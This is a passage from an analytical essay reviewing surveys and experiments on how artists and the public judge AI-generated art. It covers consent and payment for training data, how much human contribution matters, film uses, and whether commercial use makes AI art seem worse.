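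About a third of these interviews were with people who write code rather than make art, but other creative workers set similar conditions. Beginners interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) were more willing to use AI features if the artists whose work the features drew on had given permission and been paid, and they wanted to see where the data came from. According to Publishers Weekly, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, found that its respondents weren't necessarily opposed to training, but 96% wanted fair payment, 91% wanted to give permission and 87% wanted credit.

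About 81% of those writers would welcome a collective licence, under which an agency sells access to many people's work at once and shares out the money. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which described its work to the UK Parliament, already does this for text and images in books and magazines. Such a scheme would address the developers' complaint that they can't negotiate with millions of artists. It would also bring more business to the bodies that run it, and the society behind the survey part-owns the Copyright Licensing Agency.

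### Whose profit artists mind

Artists surveyed in 2023 were less hostile to AI. In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 459 artists between March and September of that year, recruiting some through social media, flyers and emails, and others through a commercial survey panel. About 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that AI art models are a positive development for art, and 80% wanted detailed disclosure of training data. Nearly half had used AI to make art, and fewer than half considered themselves professionals. The difference from the newer survey, in which 99% disliked AI, may therefore reflect who answered more than a change in artists' opinions.

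The researchers also asked what compensation would be fair if a developer trained on the artist's work. They counted 465 answers.

| What the artist would consider fair | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No payment, as long as for-profit companies don't profit either | 22.8% |
| Donating the work | 17.6% |
| A flat fee | 11.8% |
| A share of the developer's profit | 11.0% |
| None of the options | 9.0% |
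| A share of the profit from people who sell works made with the model | 6.9% |
| A share of any profit | 6.9% |
| No payment, as long as nobody else profits either | 5.8% |
| No payment | 4.7% |
| Something else | 2.2% |
| A tax on those who profit | 1.3% |

About half of the artists (51%) in Lovato and colleagues' study were willing to forgo payment. Many of them set no conditions, although the paper describes the group as caring about who was profiting. In 82 of the group's 237 answers, the artist offered to donate the work, and in 22 the artist said only that they didn't need to profit. In the other 133, or 29% of all answers, the artist ruled out profit for somebody else.

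The most common answer objects to profit, as P3 and P11 did, but mainly to a different party's profit. The question was about training, so these artists presumably meant the developers. A hobbyist who sold prints made with a non-profit organisation's model would respect their wishes, while someone who paid for a commercial generator to make pictures for fun would not, because the fee would go to the kind of company the artists wanted to exclude. This standard depends on the developer rather than the user, so it can make a private use worse than a sale.

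The wording could include a publisher that puts the model's pictures on its book covers, so some artists may have been thinking of commercial users too. But few artists mentioned users specifically. About 7% asked for a share of what people earn by selling works made with the model, and about 6% wanted nobody else to profit.

These artists didn't generally treat users as receivers of stolen goods either. When asked to imagine that someone else had generated a picture recognisably in their style, 41% agreed that the picture should belong to them, 39% that it should belong to the user, and 27% that it should belong to the developer. An artist who considered the model stolen property would be unlikely to agree that its users should own what they made with it.

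Artists combine these opinions in many ways. *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, which reanalyses the answers of 252 American artists from this survey, found 137 different combinations of opinions about threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and payment. The most common combination was held by only 18 artists. They saw AI as both a threat and a positive development, demanded disclosure and claimed ownership of pictures in their own style, but would still donate their work for training. Another artist wrote of the developers, "They have no right to profit from it."

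The reanalysis also used software that sorts sentences by meaning to compare the artists' answers with 125 news articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents. The software put every answer about ownership in a topic that readers labelled as authenticity and human creativity. The researchers had turned tick-box answers into sentences for the software to sort, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that in public debate the question of who owns a picture tends to become the question of whether it is real art.

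### What the public thinks of training

Most people who have an opinion want AI companies to acknowledge their sources. In February 2024, Pew Research Center asked 10,133 American adults whether programs that generate text and images need to credit the sources they rely on. Of those, 54% said yes, 14% said no, and about a third weren't sure. Support rose to 67% for images that imitate a current artist's style. But credit is a modest demand, and these questions were about what a program produces, so someone could want a generated picture to credit its sources without minding how the developer trained the model.

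Questions about payment and consent get clearer answers. InPublishing reported that in a YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults, 67% said companies should pay for the creators' work they have used, and 9% said they shouldn't. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which sponsored the survey and announced the result in *Public back firms paying for content to train AI models*, is a publisher and stands to gain from such payments. British opinion on scraping also seems fairly settled. YouGov put the same question to 5,406 adults in October 2024 and 9,816 in March 2026, and the share giving each of the five answers differed by no more than four percentage points between the two polls (*Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content*, 2026).

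Responses to the British government's consultation on AI and copyright were more lopsided. Nichol reported for the radio station LBC that 95% of over 10,000 respondents wanted either stronger copyright, with licences required in all cases, or no change to the law. Only 3% backed the government's proposal, which would have allowed training on artists' work unless they opted out. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, and celebrities including Elton John and Dua Lipa had been campaigning on the issue, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

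People who work in AI are more likely than the public to accept training without copyright holders' consent, though most still oppose it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 academics and industry professionals in AI, mostly in Europe. They asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes, compared with 64% and 31% of the professionals. This was a convenience sample recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the exact percentages.

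However, over half of the public respondents also used chatbots in their free time. Since 90% opposed training without consent, at least 40% must have both opposed it and used chatbots. Loakman and Lin note that developers still do most large-scale training on mass-collected data with little regard for anyone's rights. These respondents may blame the company rather than its customers, or they may feel a bit guilty but carry on because the tools are handy. Either way, many people use models despite objecting to how developers train them. The same could easily be true of image generators, although a generated picture competes with artists more directly than a chatbot's practical advice does.

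Some people may also be unaware of practices they would object to. In an American YouGov poll, 28% thought AI companies rarely or never ask permission to use someone's material, but 22% thought they usually or always do. Some of that 22% might judge a generated picture more harshly if they learned how developers train the models.

### Whether a licensed model would satisfy anyone

If training without consent or payment is what makes generative AI wrong, a properly licensed model should be acceptable for any use. Several developers offer models on something like these terms. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Adobe Firefly, which Adobe trained on licensed stock images, openly licensed material and out-of-copyright works. Getty Images trained its generator only on its own licensed library and pays royalties to contributors. The stock-image company Shutterstock has licensed millions of images to OpenAI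 and pays contributors 20% of the licensing revenue, according to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025). Its contributors can opt out of training, which is a weaker form of consent than asking them first.

Judging AI art only by whether artists consented to the training and were paid for it leads to odd results. A company could dismiss its illustrators, fill its adverts with pictures from a fully licensed generator and do nothing wrong, while a teenager who made a bedroom poster with an unlicensed one would be at fault. Few of the artists in these studies seem likely to welcome such adverts, which suggests that training is only part of what bothers them.

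The designers and visual artists whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed preferred generators trained on licensed or public-domain images, such as Adobe's Firefly, for legal as well as ethical reasons. A designer who chooses these tools to avoid a lawsuit may not care much about other artists' consent. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one graphic designer had used Firefly to make art with a stock image, but an illustrator had stopped using Adobe's tools entirely for fear that clients' work would end up in training data. Licensing the images used to train the current model does little to reassure people who don't trust how the company will train later ones.

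Other artists would refuse consent on any terms. Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony AI and propose a more flexible consent system, concede that many creatives oppose AI in their field no matter how precisely they could set the conditions. Those artists expect to lose their livelihoods if buyers turn away from original work, and a licence doesn't prevent that.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* uses an economic model to explain how payment could even speed up the displacement of artists. In the model, an online marketplace that pays nothing for training data has to make sure artists still sell enough pictures to stay, because an artist who leaves takes her data with her. Once the marketplace pays her for the data, it can raise the price of human-made pictures, steer customers towards the generator and let her sales fall to zero, and she will stay for the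 royalties. That should satisfy an artist who wanted only payment, but not one who wanted people to choose her pictures.

Artists who consent to training may still care how people use the model. P7, one of the queer artists, said that asking permission would make generative AI feel "a lot more ethical", but worried that people would use the model to make images derogatory to others. The designer's fear of far-right pictures is similar. Permission to train is usually a single yes or no, and it covers anything people later generate with the model.

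Hutiri and colleagues want to let artists attach conditions instead. Their proposed system would check each prompt against a registry before generating anything. It would refuse requests that named an artist or a work unless the rights holder had agreed to that kind of use, and the rights holder could change or withdraw the terms later. They cite the musician Grimes, who lets people use an imitation of her voice with their own original songs but not with somebody else's. The conditions could also depend on whether a use is commercial, as they already do in some Creative Commons licences. An illustrator could then let people imitate her style for a picture on their bedroom wall but not for a book cover.

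Under such a system, the difference between personal and commercial use would matter again because the artist had made it part of her consent, whether or not profit is wrong in itself. But the registry can only check prompts that refer to a particular artist. A request for a portrait of a red-haired knight names no artist, so there would be nobody to ask for consent, although thousands of artists' pictures may have helped to train the model.

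## The view that human contribution decides

On this view, AI is a tool, and using it is acceptable, even in paid work, if a person directs the result. For example, an illustrator might sketch a red-haired knight by hand, have an image generator fill in the colours, repaint the face and sell the result as a book cover. Someone else might type "red-haired knight" and sell the first picture that appears. Both make money, and both use a model trained on other artists' work, but many people would think much better of the illustrator.

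People who hold this view can approve of the book cover while thinking little of a picture a hobbyist generated in ten seconds for fun, so they needn't rank personal use above commercial use. But they have to set aside the complaint about training, because repainting an image doesn't pay the artists whose pictures the developer copied.

### Why directing a machine might be enough

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI with the industrial production of paint and the invention of photography. Hardly anyone now expects painters to grind their own pigments, or thinks that a photographer did nothing because the camera recorded the light. People credit photographers with choosing the subject, the angle and the moment. Someone who describes a scene in detail to an image generator, rejects thirty versions and crops the one they keep is also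 making choices.

The comparison with photography is limited because an image generator, unlike a camera, depends on other people's pictures. A tool can also become respectable even though it put people out of work, as photography did to portrait painters.

A separate argument is that AI lets more people make art. Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, point out that materials and studio space are expensive, and that disability, location or industry gatekeepers hold other people back. They mention lyricists who want music for their words and scriptwriters who want to see their lines performed. The film director Darren Aronofsky founded an AI studio, Primordial Soup, partly to develop scripts that had not been produced because of their cost.

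This argument works best for people who couldn't have hired anyone, such as a lyricist with no money for a composer, and is weaker for a film studio. Much of a film's cost is wages, so a film that AI makes affordable often employs fewer people. The workers who aren't hired lose nothing if the studio would otherwise have abandoned the film, but a studio could claim that it would have abandoned any film it wanted to make cheaply.

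Access also doesn't justify letting anyone sell the result, since the lyricist could enjoy her song at home without selling it. The better reason to let her sell it is that she wrote the words.

Eisenmann and colleagues gave the same image generator to 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople with similar levels of education. Each participant saw a picture and wrote a prompt, either to copy it or to produce something as different from it as possible, and software measured how similar the result was to the original. The artists' copies were more similar to the original than the laypeople's, and their intentionally different pictures were less similar. This is good evidence that directing a generator takes some skill, and that artists already have it.

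The researchers also gave both tasks to GPT-4o, a language model much less capable than today's. It matched the artists at copying and did slightly better than their average in the creative task, though it never beat the best human participants. A skilful prompt is therefore weak evidence that a person directed the work.

Professionals have a more practical reason to use AI, which is to save time on routine steps. One painter in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, a study of Chinese digital painters, found it "extremely convenient" for backgrounds. Another used it to make rough sketches to discuss with clients. Painters once left skies and drapery to paid assistants in much the same way.

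### Which parts of a film people would give to AI

If human contribution matters to audiences, they should accept AI for some tasks and reject it for others within the same product. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 adult US citizens in early October 2025 whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for filmmakers to use AI in 15 ways, including these ten.

| Use of AI in making a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
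|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Composing the musical score | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Generating all the visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| Making an entire film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | 19% |
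| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| Replacing all the actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% | 14% |

Most films that people see are commercial, so respondents were presumably judging paid work throughout. Acceptance still ranged from 64% to 11% depending on the task, and profit can't explain differences that large within one industry. Polls on advertising are a better guide to how people feel about the commercial purpose itself.

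People seem more willing to accept an AI-generated film if a person wrote the script. Only 18% accepted a film with no human actors or writers, but 33% accepted one in which a person wrote the script and AI generated everything viewers see and hear. More people still objected to the second film than approved of it.

However, respondents were less willing to accept a film with an AI-written script than a film that AI generates from a human script. The film with the AI-written script can still employ a full cast and crew, while the AI-generated film might employ a single writer, so the amount of human work doesn't explain the answers. Respondents appear to care more about which parts people make than about how much people do.

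Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?* suggests that people protect the parts they understand and grow attached to, such as acting, singing and writing. That fits the low acceptance figures for scripts and actors. It also gives a less flattering explanation for the 61% who accept AI visual effects, which is that some of them may not have realised that people contribute much to the effects. Effects artists are skilled and could lose their jobs, but few viewers know what their work involves, and films have used computer-generated effects for decades.

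Permission probably matters too. Twice as many people accepted making a living actor look younger on screen as accepted depicting a dead one, perhaps because only the living actor can consent.

Younger respondents were often stricter. Among people under 30, 49% accepted AI visual effects and 23% accepted an AI musical score, compared with 74% and 44% of people aged 65 or over. The younger group was more accepting of using AI to make actors look younger (46% against 31%). If these opinions last, generational change alone won't make AI in film more acceptable.

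### How much direction is enough

Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 US residents, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific, whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. Thirteen percent said yes without qualification, 42% chose "yes, but only if they are providing significant guidance to the AI", 31% said no and 13% weren't sure. The respondents were a convenience sample, and with 150 people, chance alone could make the 42% wrong by about eight points.

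Respondents had to decide what "significant" meant, so one who pictured a long prompt and another who pictured a week of repainting could have chosen the same answer. The question was also about who counts as an artist, not about what is morally acceptable. These are separate judgments, since a fine artist can commit forgery and someone who is not an artist does nothing wrong by making a birthday card.

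The survey shows that most respondents want a person involved at some stage of making art. Over 62% said they would like their favourite work of art less if they learned that AI had made it with no human involvement, though 32% said their feelings wouldn't change.

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* comes closer to measuring how much direction people require. Its 432 American participants took part in an online art competition that paid $25 for each of the ten best-rated entries. Of these participants, 264 made pictures with the image generator DALL-E 3. They typically generated two images before choosing one, and took about six minutes on average. People who judged someone else's entry could see every prompt, every discarded image and the time it had taken.

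On average, participants mildly agreed that the person had used creativity and effort, but neither agreed nor disagreed that the person had used skill. More than 60% still thought that this person, who had typed for only a few minutes, should have the right to display and copy the picture for both commercial and non-commercial purposes. About half thought that the artists whose work trained the model should have such rights too, and many therefore supported rights for both the person and the artists.

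Longer prompts were associated with higher ratings for authorship, while generating more images was associated with higher ratings for effort but not for authorship. These are only correlations, and longer prompts were also associated with higher scores for the picture itself, so the judges may have been giving people credit for better pictures.

Participants who both made and judged pictures attributed authorship to other people more than to themselves. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been wary of the responsibility that comes with authorship. They may also have remembered how little they had done.

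### Credit without beauty

Artists can contribute before they write a prompt, by training a model on their own earlier work. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this in two studies with 774 participants in the UK. The researchers described identical paintings as handmade, made with a standard image generator, or made with a generator personalised to the artist. Participants gave the artist more credit and authorship when the generator was personalised than when it was standard. They didn't find the painting any more beautiful, and they were no more willing to call it "true art".

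Because the paintings were identical, the extra credit can only have come from participants' beliefs about how the artist had worked. This supports the claim that human contribution affects what people think an artist deserves. However, using AI carefully may not make an artist's work more impressive to people who look for beauty or "true art".

Personalising a generator changes the artist's contribution, but it also suggests that the picture draws on the artist's own work rather than other people's. Some participants may therefore have been rewarding the artist for taking less from others. Most personalised generators start from a general model with the usual training data, but participants may not have known that.

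An earlier experiment on text, *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, suggests that people don't treat praise and blame alike. It had 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text if the language model was personalised, but personalisation made no significant difference to how much they blamed a user for a harmful one. If the same is true of pictures, a seller who barely directs the AI would get less praise for a good picture than a more involved artist, but about as much blame for an offensive one.

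### Whether audiences can see the direction

A buyer who cares about human contribution has to find out how much there was. Human direction leaves some trace in the picture. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) asked 27 visual artists and 26 other people to imagine pictures based on abstract shapes and then draw one. They gave the same shapes to an image generator, sometimes with only a basic prompt and sometimes with a participant's idea added. Then 255 people rated the drawings without being told where they came from.

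The raters found the artists' drawings the most creative and the AI's unaided drawings the least. Adding a person's idea to the prompt closed nearly half of that gap and brought the AI's drawings roughly level with those of the non-artists. But nobody could tell from a single drawing how much a person had contributed, because a middling one might come from a well-directed generator or from a person who draws badly. The researchers used an older model, and newer ones may need less help.

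Many viewers can't tell whether a person made a more polished picture. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test from late 2024 in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median reader got 60% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

Readers were also more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. They called their favourite human-made 77% of the time, while other readers called the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite and believed a person had made it. Chen and colleagues think people may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made the picture, or may enjoy it more because they already believe a person did. If the first explanation is right,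 someone who generates an attractive picture with almost no effort will often get credit for work they didn't do.

However, people who make AI art had submitted the generated pictures, and some may have put a lot of thought into them. A reader who sensed a human mind behind one of those pictures was wrong about who painted it but perhaps right that somebody had made careful choices. A label showing how much a person had contributed could separate these cases, if viewers trusted it.

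Some people object to AI even when the human contribution is obvious. Stat Significant describes furious online reviews of the horror film *Late Night With the Devil*, whose makers had used generative AI for a few graphics. Its writer enjoyed the film and would never have noticed the AI. People wrote, directed and acted in the film, so it should be easily acceptable if human contribution decides. One reviewer, a graphic designer, refused to rate it any higher because of the AI and didn't want this to become normal. That reviewer was probably thinking about designers' jobs, which a good human script doesn't protect.

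### Seventeen painters over five years

Most surveys question people only once, so they can't show whether artists change their minds after using AI. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* followed 17 Chinese digital painters, recruited through social media, from 2021 to 2025. Eleven were professionals who worked for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Each year the painters answered 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave an interview.

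| Year | Positive attitude to using generative AI in creative work | Importance of clarifying copyright and authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.18 | 7.82 |
| 2022 | 1.20 | 8.40 |
| 2023 | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| 2024 | 8.07 | 9.57 |
| 2025 | 7.57 | 9.57 |

Acceptance fell when AI pictures first flooded social media, then rose by almost seven points in two years. Dropouts can't explain the rise, because even if the painters who left after 2022 had all answered zero that year, the rest would have averaged only about 1.4. In the 2022 interviews, painters used words such as "ugly" and "trash" for AI pictures 155 times. By 2024 they had almost stopped using such words.

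*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up based only on the interviews, describes which parts of a picture the painters kept for themselves. Many were happy to let AI supply references, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough drafts for clients, but they still made the final corrections and did anything that carried their own style. One hobbyist always sketches by hand, lets AI add the base colours, then fixes the mistakes and paints the details. A professional who uses AI for backgrounds and rough layouts never lets it touch a character's face, because that would feel like "approving someone else's work instead of drawing".

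These painters mostly follow the view that human contribution decides whether a picture is acceptable, but they disagree about which contribution is essential. The hobbyist considers it to be the sketch and the finishing, and the professional considers it to be the face. A general rule about how much direction makes a picture acceptable would conflict with some of their views.

Others found no such boundary. One design student had spent years learning composition, colour and line, and by 2025 no longer knew what was left to contribute when AI could do it all in fifteen seconds. This is a concern for anyone who justifies AI art by the human contribution to it, because the part that only people can do may keep shrinking as the models improve.

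As acceptance grew over the years, the painters kept raising two objections. They asked who owned work they had made partly with AI, and whether they could stop developers from scraping their pictures. The high copyright scores are weaker evidence of opposition than they seem, because a painter who loves AI and wants to own the results would also call copyright important.

The two papers give different numbers of participants for some years and sometimes word what seems to be the same remark differently. The first paper lists one painter as leaving after 2022 but includes a 2025 quotation from them. The quotations are therefore better evidence of what the painters cared about than of their exact words.

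### Persuasion or market pressure

Some of the change looks like persuasion. The painters' average agreement that AI could reproduce artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, and their worry that it would make everyone's art look alike fell from 7.40 to 2.57. But they were also judging different software, because in 2021 "generative AI" mostly meant avatar makers and photo filters. Hobbyists became more positive too, although they had no clients to please.

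But in a comparison of five professionals and three hobbyists, the professionals became more positive. Their overall attitude reached about 8 by 2025, compared with about 6 for the hobbyists. If earning money made AI use harder to accept, one would expect the opposite. Professionals may have seen more of its benefits, or they may have had less freedom to refuse. One said in 2024, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice", because colleagues were already using it. Another heard a client ask about AI sketches as if everyone made them.

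A single rating can't distinguish between these explanations, because a painter who answers 8 may admire the tool, depend on it, or have grown used to something that once seemed wrong. Eight painters are also far too few to show how professionals and hobbyists differ in general. Speed is very important in Chinese illustration for games, online novels and comics, so pressure may have been stronger there than elsewhere. The professional artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed were far more hostile.

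The painters were a little less enthusiastic by 2025. Meng and colleagues interviewed 14 of them that year. Five reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment, and six found AI pictures monotonous. Four described communities that had split into supporters and opponents of AI, and one painter had muted several group chats to avoid both sides.

The professional painter who found AI convenient for backgrounds had objected in 2022 that training on artists' work without asking was stealing their future opportunities. By 2025, the painter could finish three or four concept drawings a day, instead of one a week, for about the same money. Clients knew the work was quick, so they asked for more revisions.

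## Whether money makes people judge AI art more harshly

If people object to profit itself, they should think less of someone who sells an AI-generated portrait of a knight than of someone who hangs the same portrait on a bedroom wall. P11, one of the queer artists, made roughly this distinction, but a few artists' remarks can't show whether most people do. Three sets of experiments provide better evidence, though their results seem to conflict at first.

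Bara and colleagues found that people objected more to AI art after learning how an image generator works, and objected especially to earning money or prestige from it (*AI contextual information shapes moral and aesthetic judgments of AI-generated visual art*, 2025). But Lee, Park and Kim found that people were more open to AI in advertising images than in artworks (*How AI's Role Impacts Perceptions of AI Ad Image vs. Artwork*, 2024). Messer found that using AI made an artist's pictures seem less authentic, but did less damage when the artist was working for profit (*Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, 2024).

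| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bara and colleagues | About 100 in each of three experiments | Whether people read how the generator works | Moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal | Lower moral ratings after the explanation, especially for earning money and acclaim |
| Lee and colleagues | 281, then 285 | Whether an AI image was an advert or an artwork | Receptivity, then appropriateness | Adverts ahead by 0.41 and 0.49 points (both about 0.3 standard deviations) |
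| Messer | 159 in the third of three experiments | Whether the artist wanted to express feelings or sell stock images, and whether AI helped | Authenticity, recognition and liking | AI cut authenticity by 2.42 points for expressive art and 1.22 for stock images (about 2.0 and 0.9 standard deviations) |

A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary, so it can be used to compare results from different scales. If two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a random person from the higher group will give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 58% of the time. If they differ by 2, this happens about 92% of the time. The preference for AI adverts over AI artworks is therefore small, while the loss of authenticity in Messer's experiment is very large.

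Only Bara and colleagues asked about right and wrong. None of the studies changed whether a picture was for sale while keeping everything else the same, so drawing conclusions about money from any of the three results requires some interpretation.

### Learning how an image generator works

Ionela Bara, who studies at ETH Zurich how people respond to art, described the experiments in *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (Scientific American, 2026). In the first experiment, participants looked at 20 landscapes and 20 portraits that the researchers had made with DALL-E 3, using prompts based on the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants also read a short text about how the software learns from captioned art and responds to prompts. The text mentioned that the captions can include the artist's name.

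Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to use AI to make such art, to earn money or prestige from it, and to label it as conventional art. Those who had read the text gave lower ratings, especially for earning money or prestige.

The text was fairly neutral and didn't mention consent, payment or artists losing work, so readers who disapproved must have drawn their own conclusions. Sorolla died in 1923, so he can't have lost commissions to DALL-E, but readers may have been thinking of living artists whose pictures were in the dataset. Or they may have felt that someone who types a painter's name into a prompt has done little to deserve money or praise.

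The result for prestige suggests that money is only part of the objection. People who knew how the generator works were also less willing to accept AI users gaining prestige, even though praise doesn't reduce another artist's income the way a lost commission does. If they object to any undeserved reward, they may also object to someone who posts generated portraits for free and enjoys the compliments. Ranking uses only by whether they make money would then underestimate objections to this non-profit use.

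A larger fall in the rating for earning money also doesn't prove that people rated selling a picture below making one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation lowered the rating for making a picture from 60 to 55 out of 100 and the rating for selling it from 75 to 60. The rating for selling would have fallen three times as far but would still be higher. That pattern seems unlikely, but Bara describes the direction of the changes without giving the ratings, so it isn't clear how far apart the ratings for making and selling were in either group.

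The same people rated both making the art and earning money from it. Someone who answers these questions together can see how they differ and may feel that the answers should differ too. The gap might have been smaller if each person had answered only one question.

The second experiment came closer to testing an actual sale. The researchers told participants that some of the pictures had been exhibited, bought or praised. Bara expected this to improve moral judgments of the pictures, because psychologists have found that prestige can make things seem morally better, but it made no clear difference.

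This counts against the claim that profit itself bothers people, because learning that somebody had sold a picture should then have lowered its moral rating. Perhaps the praise made up for the sale, since the researchers treated both as signs of success. The effect could also have been too small to detect with 100 participants. But people may object to profit mainly when asked about it, and think less about it when a sale is just another fact about a picture.

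In the third experiment, participants matched AI and human paintings with words such as "good" and "bad" as quickly as they could. They showed no strong automatic preference for either. Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time. The first experiment supports this a little, since a few sentences about training lowered people's ratings. But the matching task can't show where people's opinions came from.

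Bara's accounts of the first experiment differ on whether the explanation affected the images' aesthetic appeal. In the magazine article, she writes that it didn't, but the preprint's abstract says it reduced both "moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal" in contexts such as earning money and gaining the status of art. *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, a conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross about an earlier version of the research, also reports a decline in aesthetic appeal.

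The abstracts may be using "aesthetic appeal" in a different sense. Both mention it alongside money and status, so the researchers could have meant how acceptable it is to value AI pictures for their beauty, rather than how beautiful the pictures are. This is only a guess. All three accounts give the same moral result, but they conflict on aesthetic appeal, so it is unsafe to conclude that knowing about training changes people's ethical judgments but not their taste.

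### Adverts compared with artworks

Lee and colleagues showed 281 people an AI-generated fashion image and described it as either an advert or an artwork. People who thought it was an advert were more receptive to using AI for that purpose than people who thought it was an artwork, with average ratings of 4.19 and 3.78. In a second study, 285 American adults rated AI as more appropriate for an advert (4.69) than for an artwork (4.20).

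This seems to reverse the usual ordering, because the researchers treated adverts as commercial and artworks as noncommercial, but artists often sell their artworks. When the researchers asked participants how commercial each image seemed, the average answers were 3.09 for the advert and 3.87 for the artwork, with lower scores apparently meaning more commercial. These differ by less than one point, so many participants may have assumed that the artwork was for sale too.

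The two descriptions also differ in genre. Many people see art as an essentially human activity, but hardly anyone sees a picture advertising a jacket that way. Someone could prefer AI adverts to AI art for that reason and still think it worse to sell an AI artwork than to keep it at home.

The word "appropriate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either suitable or morally acceptable. Paper plates are more appropriate for a picnic than for a wedding, but using them at a wedding isn't immoral. Participants who rated AI as more appropriate for adverts may have meant that it suits the job, and they could still think advertisers ought to pay illustrators.

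Lee and colleagues also described the AI to different participants as a partner, a servant or a tool, and this changed how the images compared. Participants rated the artwork highest for appropriateness, effort and expense when the AI was described as a tool. The advert did better when the AI was described as a partner or servant. The researchers had expected the word "tool" to improve the artwork's ratings because it draws attention to the person using the AI.

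Participants' reactions depended on whether the researchers called the AI a tool or a partner, which shouldn't have mattered if they were reacting only to who makes money. This suggests that they cared about how much of the work a person had done, and more so for art than for advertising.

### Authenticity when the artist wants to make money

Messer, at the Bundeswehr University Munich, varied the artist's motive more directly. All 159 participants saw a collection of paintings. They read either that the artist wanted to convey inner feelings or that the artist meant to sell the images for profit on stock-image platforms. They also read either that the artist had controlled the whole process or that generative AI had helped at various stages. Regardless of the description, Messer had made the images with Adobe Firefly.

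The table shows the average ratings. "Recognition" means how much people felt the work deserved to be recognised, and "counts as art" means how strongly they felt it was art. Messer scored the last two columns out of 10 and the others on a shorter scale.

| What people read | Authenticity | Recognition | Liking | Counts as art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive art, artist alone | 5.95 | 4.09 | 7.46 | 8.85 |
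| Expressive art, with AI | 3.53 | 2.83 | 5.83 | 5.79 |
| Stock images, artist alone | 4.34 | 2.97 | 6.88 | 7.69 |
| Stock images, with AI | 3.12 | 2.82 | 6.23 | 6.10 |

Using AI lowered the expressive artist's perceived authenticity about twice as much as the stock-image seller's. It also lowered the recognition people thought the artist deserved by 1.26 points, compared with only 0.15 for the seller. Messer concludes that audiences accept AI more readily in work such as illustrations and stock images than in what they consider real art.

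However, the AI-assisted stock images still had the lowest authenticity score of all, at 3.12. Their score fell less, by 1.22, mainly because people thought less of stock images to begin with. Someone could cite the smaller fall to argue that audiences tolerate commercial AI, or the low final score to argue that they look down on it.

Wanting to sell stock images also lowered the perceived authenticity of the artist who worked alone by 1.61 points, but that of the artist who used AI by only 0.41. With about 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce a drop of 0.41. This pattern is almost the opposite of what one would expect if people saw profit from AI art as especially bad. Artists who use AI may already seem so inauthentic that a profit motive makes little further difference.

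But participants were rating authenticity, and most people don't think inauthentic pictures are immoral. A staged stock photo, for example, is inauthentic but wrongs nobody. The comparison between motives also doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the expressive artist was painting for a museum and the other for a stock library. Museums buy paintings, so the expressive artist might have earned more.

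In a further analysis of this experiment, Messer found that AI also affected how people saw the artist's motives, although the loss of creative control mattered more for authenticity. If another survey says that someone used AI but doesn't say why, some respondents may therefore assume that the person did it to save money, and judge that assumed motive as well as the picture.

### Advertising polls

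Polls on advertising show how people feel about AI when its use is clearly commercial. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, 49% of American adults took a negative view of businesses making adverts with AI, 19% took a positive view and 32% were neutral. In the same survey, 79% said they had seen an advert that looked AI-made in the past 30 days.

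Despite this general dislike, most people accepted some uses of AI. Three-quarters accepted businesses using it to help employees brainstorm or create early drafts, provided the business clearly disclosed it, and 53% accepted AI for the final text, images or video. But 62% found it unacceptable to generate people or voices, even with disclosure.

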